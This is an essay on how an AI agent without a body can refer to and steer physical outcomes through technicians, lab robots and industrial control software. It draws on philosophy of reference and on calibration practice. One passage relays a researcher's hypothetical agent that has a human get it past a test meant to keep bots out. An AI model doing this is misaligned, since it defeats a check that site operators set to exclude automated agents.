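# Borrowed grounding: how an AI agent without a body can aim at physical outcomes through people, software and automated laboratories

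## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to complete a task. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text. Many agents have no body, and so no camera, arm or thermometer of their own, but they can still change physical things by sending instructions to people, software and machines. One account of how this works, called borrowed grounding, is that an agent's words are about physical things because people and devices maintain the connection between the words and the things.

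Suppose an agent sends the message "heat sample 14 to 60 °C" to a laboratory in another city, and a heating block there warms a tube. The agent has never seen the block or the tube, and neither appears in its training data. What makes the message about that tube, rather than the tube beside it or nothing at all?

Commands like this are ordinary. Emerald Cloud Lab, a laboratory that customers operate remotely, has a software command called *Incubate* that takes a sample, a temperature, a time and a shaking rate. In the *Temperature Module* documentation from Opentrons, a maker of laboratory robots, the command for a small heating and cooling device takes only a target temperature between 4 and 95 °C. It doesn't identify sample 14. The user declares in separate lines of code which plate or tubes will sit on the device, and somebody then has to put them there. If the wrong tube is in the device,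 the command runs without error and heats the wrong tube. The tie between "sample 14" and one particular tube therefore depends on a declaration in code, a label, and whoever loaded the device.

### Reference and the symbol grounding problem

Reference is the relation between a word or symbol and the thing it stands for. The word "Paris" refers to the city, and arguably so does a map of Paris (an example from Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023). Grounding is whatever ties the symbol to the thing. Some tie has to exist, because nothing in the shape of the characters "sample 14" connects them to a tube.

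The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was criticizing AI programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. A person can interpret such a program's symbols as standing for horses or temperatures, but the person supplies that meaning, just as a reader supplies the meaning of the marks in a book. The symbol grounding problem is how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own, without being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

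Harnad's illustration is a learner of Chinese whose only source of information is a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. If the learner already speaks another language, the task is hard but perhaps possible. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, drawing on a first language and on experience of the world. If the learner has no language at all, Harnad thinks the task is impossible, because the learner is stuck on what he calls a merry-go-round, where every definition leads to more meaningless marks.

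Not every word has to be grounded directly in the senses. Someone who has learned by sight to recognise horses and stripes can be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then recognise a zebra the first time they see one. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". In Harnad's account, this inheritance happens within a single learner, whose basic words are grounded in that learner's own senses. Borrowed grounding extends the idea to several parties. The agent has the word, a technician has seen the tube, and a sensor measures the heat. The main dispute is whether a word is still grounded when its grounding is divided in this way.

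Language models differ from the programs Harnad had in mind because they compute with vectors, long lists of numbers that reflect how words occur together in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an analogous problem still arises, because a list of numbers is no more obviously about a tube than a written character is. *The Vector Grounding Problem* also distinguishes five things that researchers call grounding. Three of them link words to sensory impressions, to other words, or to entries in a database, and so connect one representation with another. Only referential grounding, as the paper calls it, connects a representation with the world, and that is the kind at issue when an agent names a sample.

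### How an agent makes a tool call

An agent of this sort acts by producing text in an agreed format. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic language models as ones that reason, act and interact. Acting usually means making a tool call, which is a structured message requesting an action from another program.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains how a model uses tools. A developer gives the model a list of available operations and the form that the inputs to each must take. To call one, the model outputs a block with the operation's name and the chosen values, such as "set temperature" and "60". Other software reads the block, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues from that result and may make further calls, until it gives a final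 answer or something else stops the loop. When the developer has written the tool, the model receives the description of its inputs and the results it returns, but never its program code.

Laboratory equipment usually involves more layers. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes an agent connected to a machine for atomic layer deposition, a process that builds up very thin films. The agent can call a small set of operations, and a translation layer passes each call to the separate software that operates the machine. A hired person can fill the same role as all this software by receiving the agent's message, doing the physical work and reporting back.

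### The embodiment objection

According to the embodiment objection, a system cannot pursue physical outcomes if it never touches the world. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) argues that human intelligence develops through sensory and physical interaction, whereas language models learn only from text and therefore "cannot perceive or act in the physical world". Taken literally, that conclusion is false of a model with tools. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems in which language models planned chemical experiments and laboratory hardware carried them out. But the objection has more careful versions, which identify different problems.

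Venkatesh Rao's essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, from the time of the early model GPT-3, argues that the problem lies in the training data. Rao says an infant's visual field is about the world because a world produces it and the infant can sort its experience into itself and everything else. In Rao's view, text and images scraped from the internet are a jumble of recordings and remarks that "isn't about anything" in that way. A system trained on them lacks a place in the world with a boundary around it, and a material body whose fate matters to it. If Rao is right, training cannot have made the terms "sample 14" or "heat" about anything.

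In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, the AI researcher Walid Saba argues that a language model cannot follow a plan to any goal, harmful or otherwise, because it cannot decide what is true. In his account, reaching a goal requires a plan made of sub-goals, and a system has to know that it has achieved each sub-goal before it moves on to the next. To know this, it must know that something is now true that was not true before.

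Saba's requirement is fair, because an agent that adds a reagent without knowing whether the tube has reached 60 °C will eventually ruin the experiment. The claim that a language model cannot meet this requirement is weaker. A model with only its training text could not know whether a tube in another city is warm, but neither could a chemist without a thermometer. An agent that controls the Opentrons device can read its status, which changes to "holding at target" when the device reaches the set temperature. Saba's point still holds in part, because such a reading can mislead. Opentrons reports the temperature of the device's deck, where the tube sits, not of the liquid inside the tube. In a simulated run, which involves no heater or sample, the software still returns a temperature, which is 0 if the user has set no target. An agent that mistook this value for a measurement would conclude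 that a real sample was freezing.

### The borrowed grounding argument

The reply to the objection can be written as an argument with three premises, reconstructed from several lines of work whose authors do not all draw the same conclusion.

1. Designers, calibration and staff already tie commands and readings to physical states.
2. A competent user of those commands and readings inherits the ties.
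3. Steering a physical outcome takes such ties plus feedback. It does not take bodily contact of one's own.

So an agent without a body can aim at physical outcomes.

The conclusion holds only for an agent that actually is a competent user and gets feedback. It is a claim about what is possible, not about every chatbot with an internet connection.

Designers and staff have not necessarily made the ties for every machine. Zhu and colleagues point out that an instrument's results are meaningful only when they come with physical units, a calibration reference and an uncertainty. A bare "60" could be Celsius or Fahrenheit, from a sensor that somebody checked last week or one that has drifted for a year. They say the common formats for describing tools to language models do not express these things, and they propose a new protocol to fill the gap. The protocol is a design on paper and has not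 yet had a large-scale trial, but the gap matters here because an agent cannot borrow a tie that nobody has made.

The second premise depends heavily on the word "competent". *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) reports that language models reliably produce instrument commands that are correct in form but physically unreasonable, such as tilting a microscope stage by 95 degrees, setting a negative exposure, or selecting a region of interest outside the image. The tilt command still seems to refer to a real stage, but the agent lacks a sense of what the stage can do. The paper reasonably treats this as a fault to fix in the protocol's design, but some of the competence would then belong to the interface.

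Some critics accept that the ties are borrowed but think this makes them less of an achievement. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because they work with content that humans have already grounded. On this view, the models add nothing to that grounding and can only weaken it when they make things up. A defender of the borrowed grounding argument can agree with most of this, because borrowed grounding can still connect an agent to the same things in the world. The warning about made-up content is a stronger objection to an agent that gets no feedback, since nothing would correct its errors.

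In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) make a claim similar to the one that bodily contact is unnecessary. They define grounding as assigning consistent, causal values to symbols based on things outside the symbols, and argue that an agent can be grounded and intelligent without any presence in physical space. They imagine a language-model agent that tries to earn money on the internet. When it meets a check it cannot pass, such as a test designed to keep bots out, it tells a cooperative human what to do. The human follows the instructions and contributes no ideas.

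This only partly supports the third premise. Ma and Narayanan are defending a claim about intelligence, and their agent works mainly in a digital environment. They concede that physical intuition may need a body, but answer that an agent can reach goals in a non-embodied environment without that intuition. This answer does not cover sample 14, because warming a tube is a physical goal, the kind for which physical intuition is most likely to matter. The borrowed grounding argument has to claim that, for at least some tasks, the people and devices the agent works through can supply what it lacks.

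### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about agents without bodies often start with one question and answer another. The debate involves at least four questions: whether the agent's words refer to anything, whether it can steer the outcome, whether it understands what it is doing, and whether it needs a body.

Reference and control can occur separately. Historians refer to Julius Caesar but cannot affect him, while a thermostat controls a room's temperature without referring to it. Harnad uses the thermostat as an example of a device that behaves in line with a rule without representing that rule internally. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that the strings of text in the training data have natural histories, which may be enough to connect a model's words with the world. Philosophers call the corresponding practice among human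 speakers reference borrowing. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, it would not follow that an agent can control the things its words refer to. The borrowed grounding argument needs effective reference, which here means reference and control together, along with reports that reveal when control has failed.

Whether a model understands anything is a separate question from whether its words are grounded. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models can achieve referential grounding, and expressly decline to say whether those models understand anything. Rao and Saba separate the questions less carefully. Rao's essay is largely about whether there is anything it is like to be an AI system, and it claims in passing that internet data are about nothing. Saba's argument about checking sub-goals is part of a broader argument that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.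 Even if the broader argument is entirely correct, the agent's command can still bring the tube to 60 °C.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds convergent evidence that human concepts rest on sensing and moving, but judges that the strong claim, that a disembodied system cannot achieve general intelligence, goes beyond the evidence. The same paper describes current language models as dealing with the physical world entirely through descriptions that humans supply. This is too narrow for an agent that can read a thermometer through a tool call, since no human describes the temperature to it. Harnad's own answer to the grounding problem required the senses and capacities of a robot, and some tasks may need them. Freeing a jammed stopper without breaking the glass, for example, takes skill that people mostly learn with their hands, whereas holding a tube at 60 °C takes a target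 temperature and a working heater.

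## Borrowing reference from other speakers

The second premise of the borrowed grounding argument is that a competent user of commands and readings inherits their ties to physical things. Human speakers routinely inherit such ties. Most people who talk about Aristotle or Neptune have never seen either, but they can refer to both because others used the names first. Philosophers have worked out in some detail how this happens, and we can check whether their accounts fit an agent.

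Much of the recent debate concerns names that a language model learned in training, such as "Paris". But the agent usually first encounters the label "Tank 7" during a job, in a technician's message or in a list of equipment that a program returns. It couldn't have learned from its training text which tank the label names, so it has to get the reference from the people and programs it is dealing with.

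### How a name passes from speaker to speaker

An older view, which philosophers usually trace to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, holds that a name refers through a description, so "Aristotle" refers to whoever best fits what the speaker believes about Aristotle. Saul Kripke objected in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that speakers often know too little for this to work, or believe things that are false. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* gives an updated example. Martha has been cut off from the news for years and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Her only belief about him is false, but if she asks whether Obama is still alive, she is asking about Obama.

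In Kripke's alternative, reference passes along a chain of communication. Somebody first names a thing by pointing at it or describing it, which Kripke calls an initial baptism. Others learn the name from that person and pass it on. Someone at the far end of the chain who has only heard the physicist Richard Feynman mentioned in the marketplace can refer to Feynman without knowing what he discovered or how he differs from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann.

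Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, calls the two parts of this process grounding and borrowing. Grounding, in his narrower use of the word, is a causal link that forms when a speaker perceives the thing named. Speakers who haven't perceived it borrow the name's reference from other speakers. A technician who writes "14" on a tube while holding it grounds the label, and an agent that reads the technician's message borrows its reference. Devitt adds that a name typically has many groundings, because people keep using it while looking at its bearer. Each time a technician picks up the tube and calls it sample 14, the technician grounds the label again.

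A few names, such as "Jack the Ripper", work differently. That name refers to whoever committed certain murders, and nobody had to see the murderer to introduce it. Laboratory labels can be of either sort. "Sample 14" may name the particular tube that a technician marked, or it may mean whatever sits in position 14 of the rack. Both uses refer to the same tube until somebody moves it. If somebody swaps it with another tube, the first use still refers to the marked tube, but the second refers to the one now in position 14. Devitt allows that people can borrow names of both sorts, so an agent presumably can too, but it risks not knowing which sort it has. An agent can also introduce a name itself, for example by telling a technician to call the tube in position 14 "the control". Koch thinks language models could do this by description, though not by pointing.

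### The division of linguistic labour

Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his ideas of the two trees were the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with a speaker like Putnam who points at an elm and says "This is a beech". He has said something false, which he could not have done if his word "beech" covered both trees or neither.

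Putnam explained such cases by a division of linguistic labour. Many people buy, wear and talk about gold, but only some of them need to be able to tell it from other yellow metals, and the rest can rely on those who can. In a laboratory, the technicians and instruments may do all the identifying for the agent. Putnam's argument suggests that the agent's words can still refer, since a speaker can use a word correctly without being able to identify what it names.

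Somebody still has to be able to pick out the right object for the agent to affect it. Suppose a spilled solvent dissolves the labels on tubes 14 and 15. "Sample 14" plausibly still refers to the tube that the technician originally marked, but nobody can now warm that tube on request except by luck, so the agent has lost effective reference to it.

Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, an English speaker and her counterpart on Twin Earth have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Her word refers to H2O and her counterpart's to XYZ, because those are the substances their communities have been naming.

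A practical version of this is easy to build with two copies of one agent. Both copies get identical instructions, but they are connected to laboratories in different cities that number their samples in the same way. When both send "heat sample 14 to 60 °C", two different tubes get warm. Nothing inside either copy distinguishes its tube from the other one. Each copy's command refers to a different tube because each is connected to a different laboratory, and Putnam would expect the reference of a borrowed label to depend on such a connection.

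### What a borrower needs

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to borrow a word successfully. The conditions they repeatedly propose are a causal link to earlier users of the word, some correct knowledge of the kind of thing it names, and an intention to use it as those users do.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* gives Putnam's version of the causal condition, that a term refers to an object only if an appropriate causal connection links them. Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate the condition with two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants happen to trace the words in sand. In the other, a logic student called Luke reads this mistaken claim in a very short article and texts it to a friend. (Kurt Gödel proved the result.) Luke's "Peano" refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano because Luke got the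 name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. The ants' pattern has no such history, so it refers to nobody.

An agent that copies "sample 14" from a technician's message is in Luke's position. Its link to earlier users is often easier to trace than a human speaker's, because the message is in a log. The condition fails when the agent makes up a label, such as "sample 41", that nobody has mentioned to it. If the laboratory has no sample 41, the software can reject the command. If there is one, the agent affects a real tube without having borrowed any reference to it, and the software receives a command that looks like any other.

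A causal link also may not be enough. Kripke noted that "Santa Claus" has a causal history going back to a real saint, but that children who use the name are probably not talking about him. The use of a word has to stay steady as speakers pass it on, and the intention condition is supposed to ensure this.

The knowledge condition is fairly weak. In Putnam's account, speakers have to share a rough stereotype of what they are talking about. Someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not really acquired the word "tiger". For "elm", knowing that elms are trees is nearly enough. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require drawing some ordinary inferences, such as the inference from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". They see no special difficulty here for language models, because these models learn just such connections between words.

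An agent that treats sample 14 as a liquid in a tube, which can spill, evaporate or boil, easily knows enough by this standard. So does an agent that orders a microscope stage to tilt by 95 degrees, because it still knows roughly what a stage is. Premise 2 therefore requires more competence than reference does. Luke can refer to Peano even if the only thing he thinks he knows about him is false. An agent that was as wrong about sample 14 could still refer to it but would probably ruin it.

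### The dispute over intention

Kripke held that to borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use the name with the same reference as the person they learned it from. In his example of failure, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. The new use is causally linked to the emperor, but it refers to the aardvark. If an agent cannot have intentions, it seems unable to meet Kripke's condition.

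Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a demanding version of the condition from a modest one. The demanding version requires a speaker to intend to refer to whatever fits their substantive beliefs. Luke is a counterexample, because his beliefs fit Gödel but his word refers to Peano. The modest version requires only an implicit intention to go along with the community's use of the word, of the kind a small child might have. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have even this intention. Intending may require consciousness or goals of one's own, and someone could argue that models lack these. They advise against holding models to a higher standard than children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

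Koch assumes that language models have no mental states but argues that they can still meet the requirement. He separates learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so later uses need no fresh intention to conform, as long as the speaker does not decide to use the name differently. When the speaker first learns the name, something must ensure continuity with earlier use, and in people an intention does this. Koch argues that a language model's design does the same, because developers build models to apply words as the training texts apply them.

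Labels that an agent learns while working need a somewhat different argument. Koch accepts that a chatbot could pick up a name from a user during a conversation and inherit its reference. But he points out that most models do not learn from these conversations afterwards, so the borrowed reference stays within the chat. An agent can avoid this limit by saving notes. When it reads "tank 7" in its notes in a later session, the notes become another link in the chain, though they may be out of date.

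Koch's claim that a model's design rules out cases like the aardvark also has a problem. A user can tell a model to call an aardvark "Napoleon" for the rest of the conversation, and it will normally comply. This weakens the claim about training, but an agent in a laboratory needs this flexibility, because it has to adopt local usage even when the words mean something else elsewhere. The design then has to ensure that the agent keeps following the conversation's usage. No model does this perfectly, and over a long job an agent may mix up 14 and 41. People make the same slip without losing the ability to refer to things, and the aardvark example concerned a deliberate change of use rather than a slip.

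Devitt would drop the condition, because he thinks referential intentions have no place in a theory of language. He describes borrowing as a largely unconscious process that happens when a speaker hears a competent speaker use a name. The borrower does not have to defer to anyone, or even know that she has borrowed the name. This seems to help the agent a lot, but Devitt's theory still explains a name's reference through the speaker's thoughts and an entry in her mental lexicon. Someone who doubts that a language model has thoughts will therefore doubt that it can borrow in Devitt's sense. Koch replies that one can get a similar result from theories like Devitt's, even though they are written in mental terms.

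Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the whole approach. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention, that language models cannot plausibly have them, and that appealing to deference does not make up for the lack. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names join human chains of communication, but holds that its outputs can still have meaning through the intentions of the model's designers. This account needs some extension to cover "sample 14", which the designers have never heard of. The relevant intentions would presumably be those of whoever connected the agent to the laboratory's software.

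Jessica Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) starts from the critiques of description theories by Kripke and the philosopher Keith Donnellan. According to Devitt, Pepp also questions a part of Kripke's account more basic than the intention condition, namely that a name refers by tracing back to its introduction.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Mitchell Green calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and proposes a way to avoid the chain picture. Green starts from the philosopher John Austin's idea of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as words of some language. A person who knows no Swahili can utter "Mbwa anabweka" while treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb, and the first word still refers to dogs. Dust that settled in the shape of those letters would contain no words. Since language models are sensitive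 to grammar, Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings.

Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that phatic acts themselves require an intention. Someone who coughs and makes a sound just like "go" has not said "go", however good their English is. If that is right, Green's proposal requires intention, which it was meant to do without. Koch also replies to Green's objection that models and people use words very differently. A person who cannot apologise or give warnings could still refer to things by name, so a model's other limitations do not show that it cannot refer to things.

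None of these arguments is decisive, and Mandelkern and Linzen say so of their own. It helps to distinguish what a word refers to from what its user has in mind. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, recommends judging language models by theories of linguistic content rather than mental content, and Koch likewise limits his claim to what the words refer to. For labels like "tank 7", the case for borrowed reference in this limited sense is fairly good, because the agent's use of the label depends on the staff's use and changes when they correct it, which they can do in the same conversation. The case that the agent itself means something by the label is weaker.

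If the sceptics are right, the agent's message has no meaning of its own, but the practical consequences are limited. A technician can still find the tube from her own understanding of the words, and software can find it by looking up an entry.

### Putnam's talking machines

Putnam also gave an argument that appears to count against the agent. *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) begins with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill, although the ant has not drawn Churchill. Putnam then imagines a machine whose conversation people cannot tell from a human's. The machine has no sense organs or limbs, and its program has no way to take in sensory signals or control a body. It can talk at length about apples but could not recognise one. Putnam points out that two such machines talking to each other would carry on in the same way even if the rest of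 the world disappeared.

Putnam concludes that their talk does not refer to apples, because no perception of apples leads to it and it leads to no action involving apples. Human talk has both connections. Seeing an apple leads a person to say "I see an apple", and deciding to buy some leads to a trip to the shop. Putnam calls the first kind of connection a language entry rule and the second a language exit rule.

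He also considers the reply that the machine is causally connected to apples through its programmers, who have seen them. He thinks this connection is too weak, mainly because the machine's conversation about apples would not change if apples ceased to exist.

An agent with working tools is connected to the world through both its inputs and its outputs. A temperature reading affects what the agent writes next, and the agent's tool call warms a heating block. If somebody removes the block, the next command should return an error, and the agent can stop talking as though the block were there. Putnam's machine lacked this sensitivity. It had no access to sensors or heaters, whether its own or borrowed, so his argument does not show that they must belong to the agent.

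The connections do not cover everything the agent talks about. A heating device that measures only its own surface cannot detect whether it holds a tube. If sample 14 has been thrown away, the agent will go on describing its progress, just as Putnam's machine described apples. So this device alone may let the agent escape the argument for "the heating block", but not for "sample 14". A camera over the device could supply the missing connection, as could a technician who reports that the slot is empty.

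Putnam's elm example suggests that a connection through a technician is good enough. If every elm died tomorrow, a person who cannot recognise elms would not notice by looking at trees, but they would hear about it from somebody who can. Putnam's two machines have only each other, so they have no such person to hear from.

Mandelkern and Linzen describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates with the world only through text on a screen. He gradually learns to use it competently and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" They think most people would accept that Izzy can refer to things outside the chamber, because he has joined a community of speakers whose words already refer to them. Izzy is an imperfect model for an AI agent, however, because he is a person and so presumably has intentions. The example is more useful as an argument against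 the idea that sensory isolation alone prevents reference.

It also matters that Izzy's correspondents interact with the physical world. An agent whose tools are all simulations is like one of Putnam's two machines talking to the other. Its commands and readings may look the same as those of an agent connected to a real laboratory, but nothing it says would depend on what happens to any tube. The same is true of two language-model agents that plan an experiment together and never run it.

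### Madagascar and the wrong tank

A name can change its reference as it passes along a chain of communication, even when nobody means it to, and this weakness matters a good deal for agents. In *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), Gareth Evans imagined a nurse who accidentally swaps two newborn babies after their mothers have named them. Nobody ever finds out. The man everyone calls Jack has that name because a woman gave it to a different baby, but it is now his name. If reference followed the chain back to the original naming, people who talked about Jack would be talking about the other man.

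Evans also had a real example, the name "Madagascar", which originally belonged to part of the African mainland and moved to the island through a misunderstanding by Marco Polo. *Notes on Marco Polo*, available online from the Digital Silk Road Project, traces the name to a misreading of Polo's word for Mogadishu, which the mapmaker Martin Behaim put on his globe as the name of an island in the late fifteenth century. Polo had called the place an island, which *Notes on Marco Polo* attributes to the Arabic word *jazirah*, which can mean either an island or a peninsula.

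Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, simplifies the story to show the difficulty for Kripke. Polo hears the name from sailors and intends to use it as they do, and everyone who reads Polo intends to use it as he does. Around 1500 the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias comes across a large island where his map shows "Madagascar" and calls it by that name. (The real Dias called it Saint Lawrence, and the old name was attached to it later.) Everyone in the chain meets Kripke's intention condition, but the name still ends up on the wrong place.

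Devitt's idea of multiple groundings explains how this can happen. When people repeatedly use a name while looking at a new object, the pattern of groundings changes, and eventually so does the reference. A single mistake does not change it. Suppose a technician looks at tank 8, takes it for tank 7 and reports that tank 7 is leaking. In Devitt's terms, the words designate tank 7, although the technician has tank 8 in mind. If an agent then sends a plumber to tank 7, it has interpreted the words correctly, but the leak won't get fixed because it is in tank 8.

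Suppose that tank 7 contains acid and tank 8 contains water, and that a contractor repaints both and accidentally swaps the numbers. On the first day, "tank 7" plausibly still refers to the acid tank, and anyone who trusts the paint is making a mistake. But over the next few months, the staff sample, refill and inspect the water tank under the name "tank 7". Eventually the name refers to the water tank, just as "Madagascar" came to refer to the island. The agent had no part in the change, and nobody has told it. When it writes "tank 7" in a new message, it now refers to the water tank, because that is how the staff use the name. In the notes it saved before the repainting, "tank 7" still refers to the acid tank. If the agent combines the notes with new messages, it will conclude that the water tank contains acid and that the acid tank is safe to drain.

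The agent is less able than the staff to notice when a label has changed what it refers to. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) explains Evans's example through two kinds of intention. A sailor may intend to talk about whatever earlier speakers called "Madagascar", and may also intend to talk about the island in front of him. When the two intentions pick out different things, somebody has a chance to notice. A technician standing beside a tank can likewise have both intentions, and may remember that the tank beside the stairs used to be number 8. An agent that has only the label can only follow other people's use of it, so it has nothing of its own to compare that use with.

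Michaelson defends the chain picture by allowing unintentional baptisms. In this account, whether a stray use of a name was a mistake or the start of a new practice can depend on what people do afterwards. That may well be the right account of the name "Madagascar", but an agent deciding whether to open a drain can't wait for later usage to settle what a tank's name refers to. It needs to know which tank the next command will reach.

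Plants use permanent equipment tags partly to prevent this kind of drift. An agent can also ask for evidence that does not depend on the tank's number, such as a photograph of the tank and its surroundings or a test of its contents. A level reading helps only if the sensor's label still refers to the right tank. If the control program now connects both the valve and the level sensor called "tank 7" to the neighbouring tank, the agent can order tank 7 drained, see the level fall at the expected rate, and get no sign that it has emptied the wrong tank.

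## How commands and readings get their physical meaning

In the tank example, an agent drained the wrong tank because the control program linked a familiar name to the wrong valve and sensor. Premise 1 of the borrowed grounding argument is that designers, calibration and staff already tie commands and readings to physical states. Industrial plants are a good place to test this premise, because people have run them through software for decades. An operator in a control room usually changes a temperature by typing a number and sees the result as another number on a screen. Neither the operator nor an agent with access to the same software touches the vessel, so both rely on the same names, wiring, units and calibration.

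### From a typed number to a valve

Suppose an agent is trying to hold a steam-heated vessel at 60 °C. It makes a tool call that writes 60 to the equipment tag TIC-107.SP. An equipment tag is a label that identifies one device or signal in a control system. By a common convention in process plants, T stands for temperature, IC for an indicating controller, and 107 for this vessel's control loop. SP stands for setpoint, the value the controller has to hold.

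Other sites build their tags differently. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in ALS EPICS Event Logs* (2025) describes the naming convention at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that produces X-rays for research. Each name gives the system, then the device, then the signal, and the system and device names must come from an agreed list.

Older names can be much harder to interpret. At a small free-electron laser in Santa Barbara, for example, the setpoint for the terminal voltage has the address TMVST. In *From Natural Language to Control Signals*, Hellert, Agladze and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a dictionary that paired about 300 such addresses with descriptive names and explanations. The model then found exactly the right signals for more than 90% of 30 test requests written by experts. Accuracy across four facilities, using several methods, was between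 90% and 97%. The laser's software also checked that every suggested signal existed. This check removes invented addresses, but it would pass a real address that belongs to the wrong magnet.

Many signals come in pairs, one for the setpoint and one for the readback, the value the equipment returns. At another facility in the same study, the two names differed only in their endings, SP or RB. An agent that read the SP signal to check its work would get back the 60 it had just written, whatever the vessel's temperature.

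The tag then has to lead to the right equipment. In many plants it leads to a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a rugged computer that runs machinery. *PLCBench* (2026) notes that PLCs differ in how they identify a signal. To start a pump, software might have to use a name on one PLC and the number of a memory location, called a register, on another. Control engineers keep the table that links tags to registers. If they move a register during an upgrade and forget to update the table, the tag can end up controlling a different device.

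A PLC repeatedly reads the sensors, computes new outputs from its program and settings, and sends them to the valves and motors. If the setpoint is 60 and the measured temperature is 52, the program opens the steam valve further, so the agent doesn't have to choose a valve position. The output travels along a wire to the valve, where a motor or compressed air moves the stem. An electrician connected that wire by following a drawing. If the electrician had run it to the next vessel's valve by mistake, the agent's message would look the same.

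### From the vessel back to a number

The temperature sensor is often a thin piece of platinum, whose electrical resistance rises from 100 ohms at 0 °C to about 123 ohms at 60 °C. A transmitter converts the resistance into a current that runs from 4 milliamps (mA) at the bottom of the transmitter's range to 20 mA at the top. The scale starts at 4 mA so that a broken wire, which carries no current, isn't mistaken for a cold vessel.

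The control software then converts the current into degrees. If an engineer has set the range to 0–200 °C, the formula is:

temperature = (current − 4) ÷ 16 × 200

A current of 8.8 mA therefore gives 60 °C. The 200 in the formula is a setting somebody typed in, and the software cannot check whether it is right.

Some systems add another layer to make signals easier for the agent to use. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one in which a program monitors the raw PLC signals and turns them into labelled events before the language model receives them. The agent then also depends on whoever wrote the labels.

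| Tie | Who or what maintains it | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words to tag | Whoever writes the signal descriptions | The description fits a neighbouring loop |
| Tag to register | Control engineers | An upgrade moves the register |
| Controller to valve | Electricians and their drawings | Somebody swaps two wires |
| Valve signal to valve position | Maintenance technicians | The stem sticks |
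| Temperature to current | The physics of platinum, and periodic calibration | The sensor drifts |
| Current to degrees | The engineer who enters the range | A new transmitter has another range |
| Number to unit | The specification that both sides agreed on | One side uses a different unit |

### Calibration and traceability

Sensors and electronics age, even though the physics of platinum doesn't change. NIST's *GMP 11* (2019), a calibration guide from the US national measurement institute, warns that measurement processes often deteriorate with time or use. A calibration shows how accurate an instrument was on the day it was tested, so laboratories have to repeat it to find out whether the error has grown.

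To calibrate the vessel's sensor, a technician might put it in a warm bath beside a more accurate thermometer and record the difference. Somebody will have compared that thermometer with a still more accurate one, and so on up to a national or international standard. Under the definition NIST takes from the international vocabulary of measurement, a measurement has metrological traceability if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to such a reference, with each calibration contributing to the stated uncertainty. The chain resembles the chain of speakers that passes on a name, except that each link has a record and an estimate of its error.

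NIST's policy makes the provider of a result responsible for supporting a claim of traceability, and the user responsible for assessing it. An agent that accepts every reading without checking isn't assessing the claim, although plant staff may have done so on its behalf. A traceable measurement may still not be good enough for a particular purpose. For example, a sensor with a well-documented uncertainty of 3 degrees cannot confirm that a vessel is within 1 degree of 60. NIST's *GMP 13*, a template for documenting traceability, also points out that traceability doesn't rule out mistakes.

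### The wrong transmitter

Suppose the vessel's transmitter fails, and a technician replaces it with one that has a range of 0–150 °C. Nobody updates the software, which still converts the current as though the range were 0–200 °C. When the agent requests 60 °C, the controller adjusts the steam until the current is 8.8 mA, which its formula converts to 60 °C. But on the new transmitter, 8.8 mA corresponds to (8.8 − 4) ÷ 16 × 150 = 45 °C, so the loop holds the vessel at 45 °C while every report shows 60 °C.

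Feedback doesn't help because the controller uses the false reading to decide how much steam to supply. The agent can check the trend, request another reading or compare today's log with yesterday's, but all these numbers come from the same current and formula. Even a perfect calibration certificate for the new transmitter would cover only the current it sends. The mistake is in the conversion that follows, so the 60 on the screen is not traceable even though the current is.

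Here the tag still refers to the temperature of the right vessel, and the agent's commands still change that temperature. But effective reference has failed, because the commands don't produce the intended value and the reports don't reveal this.

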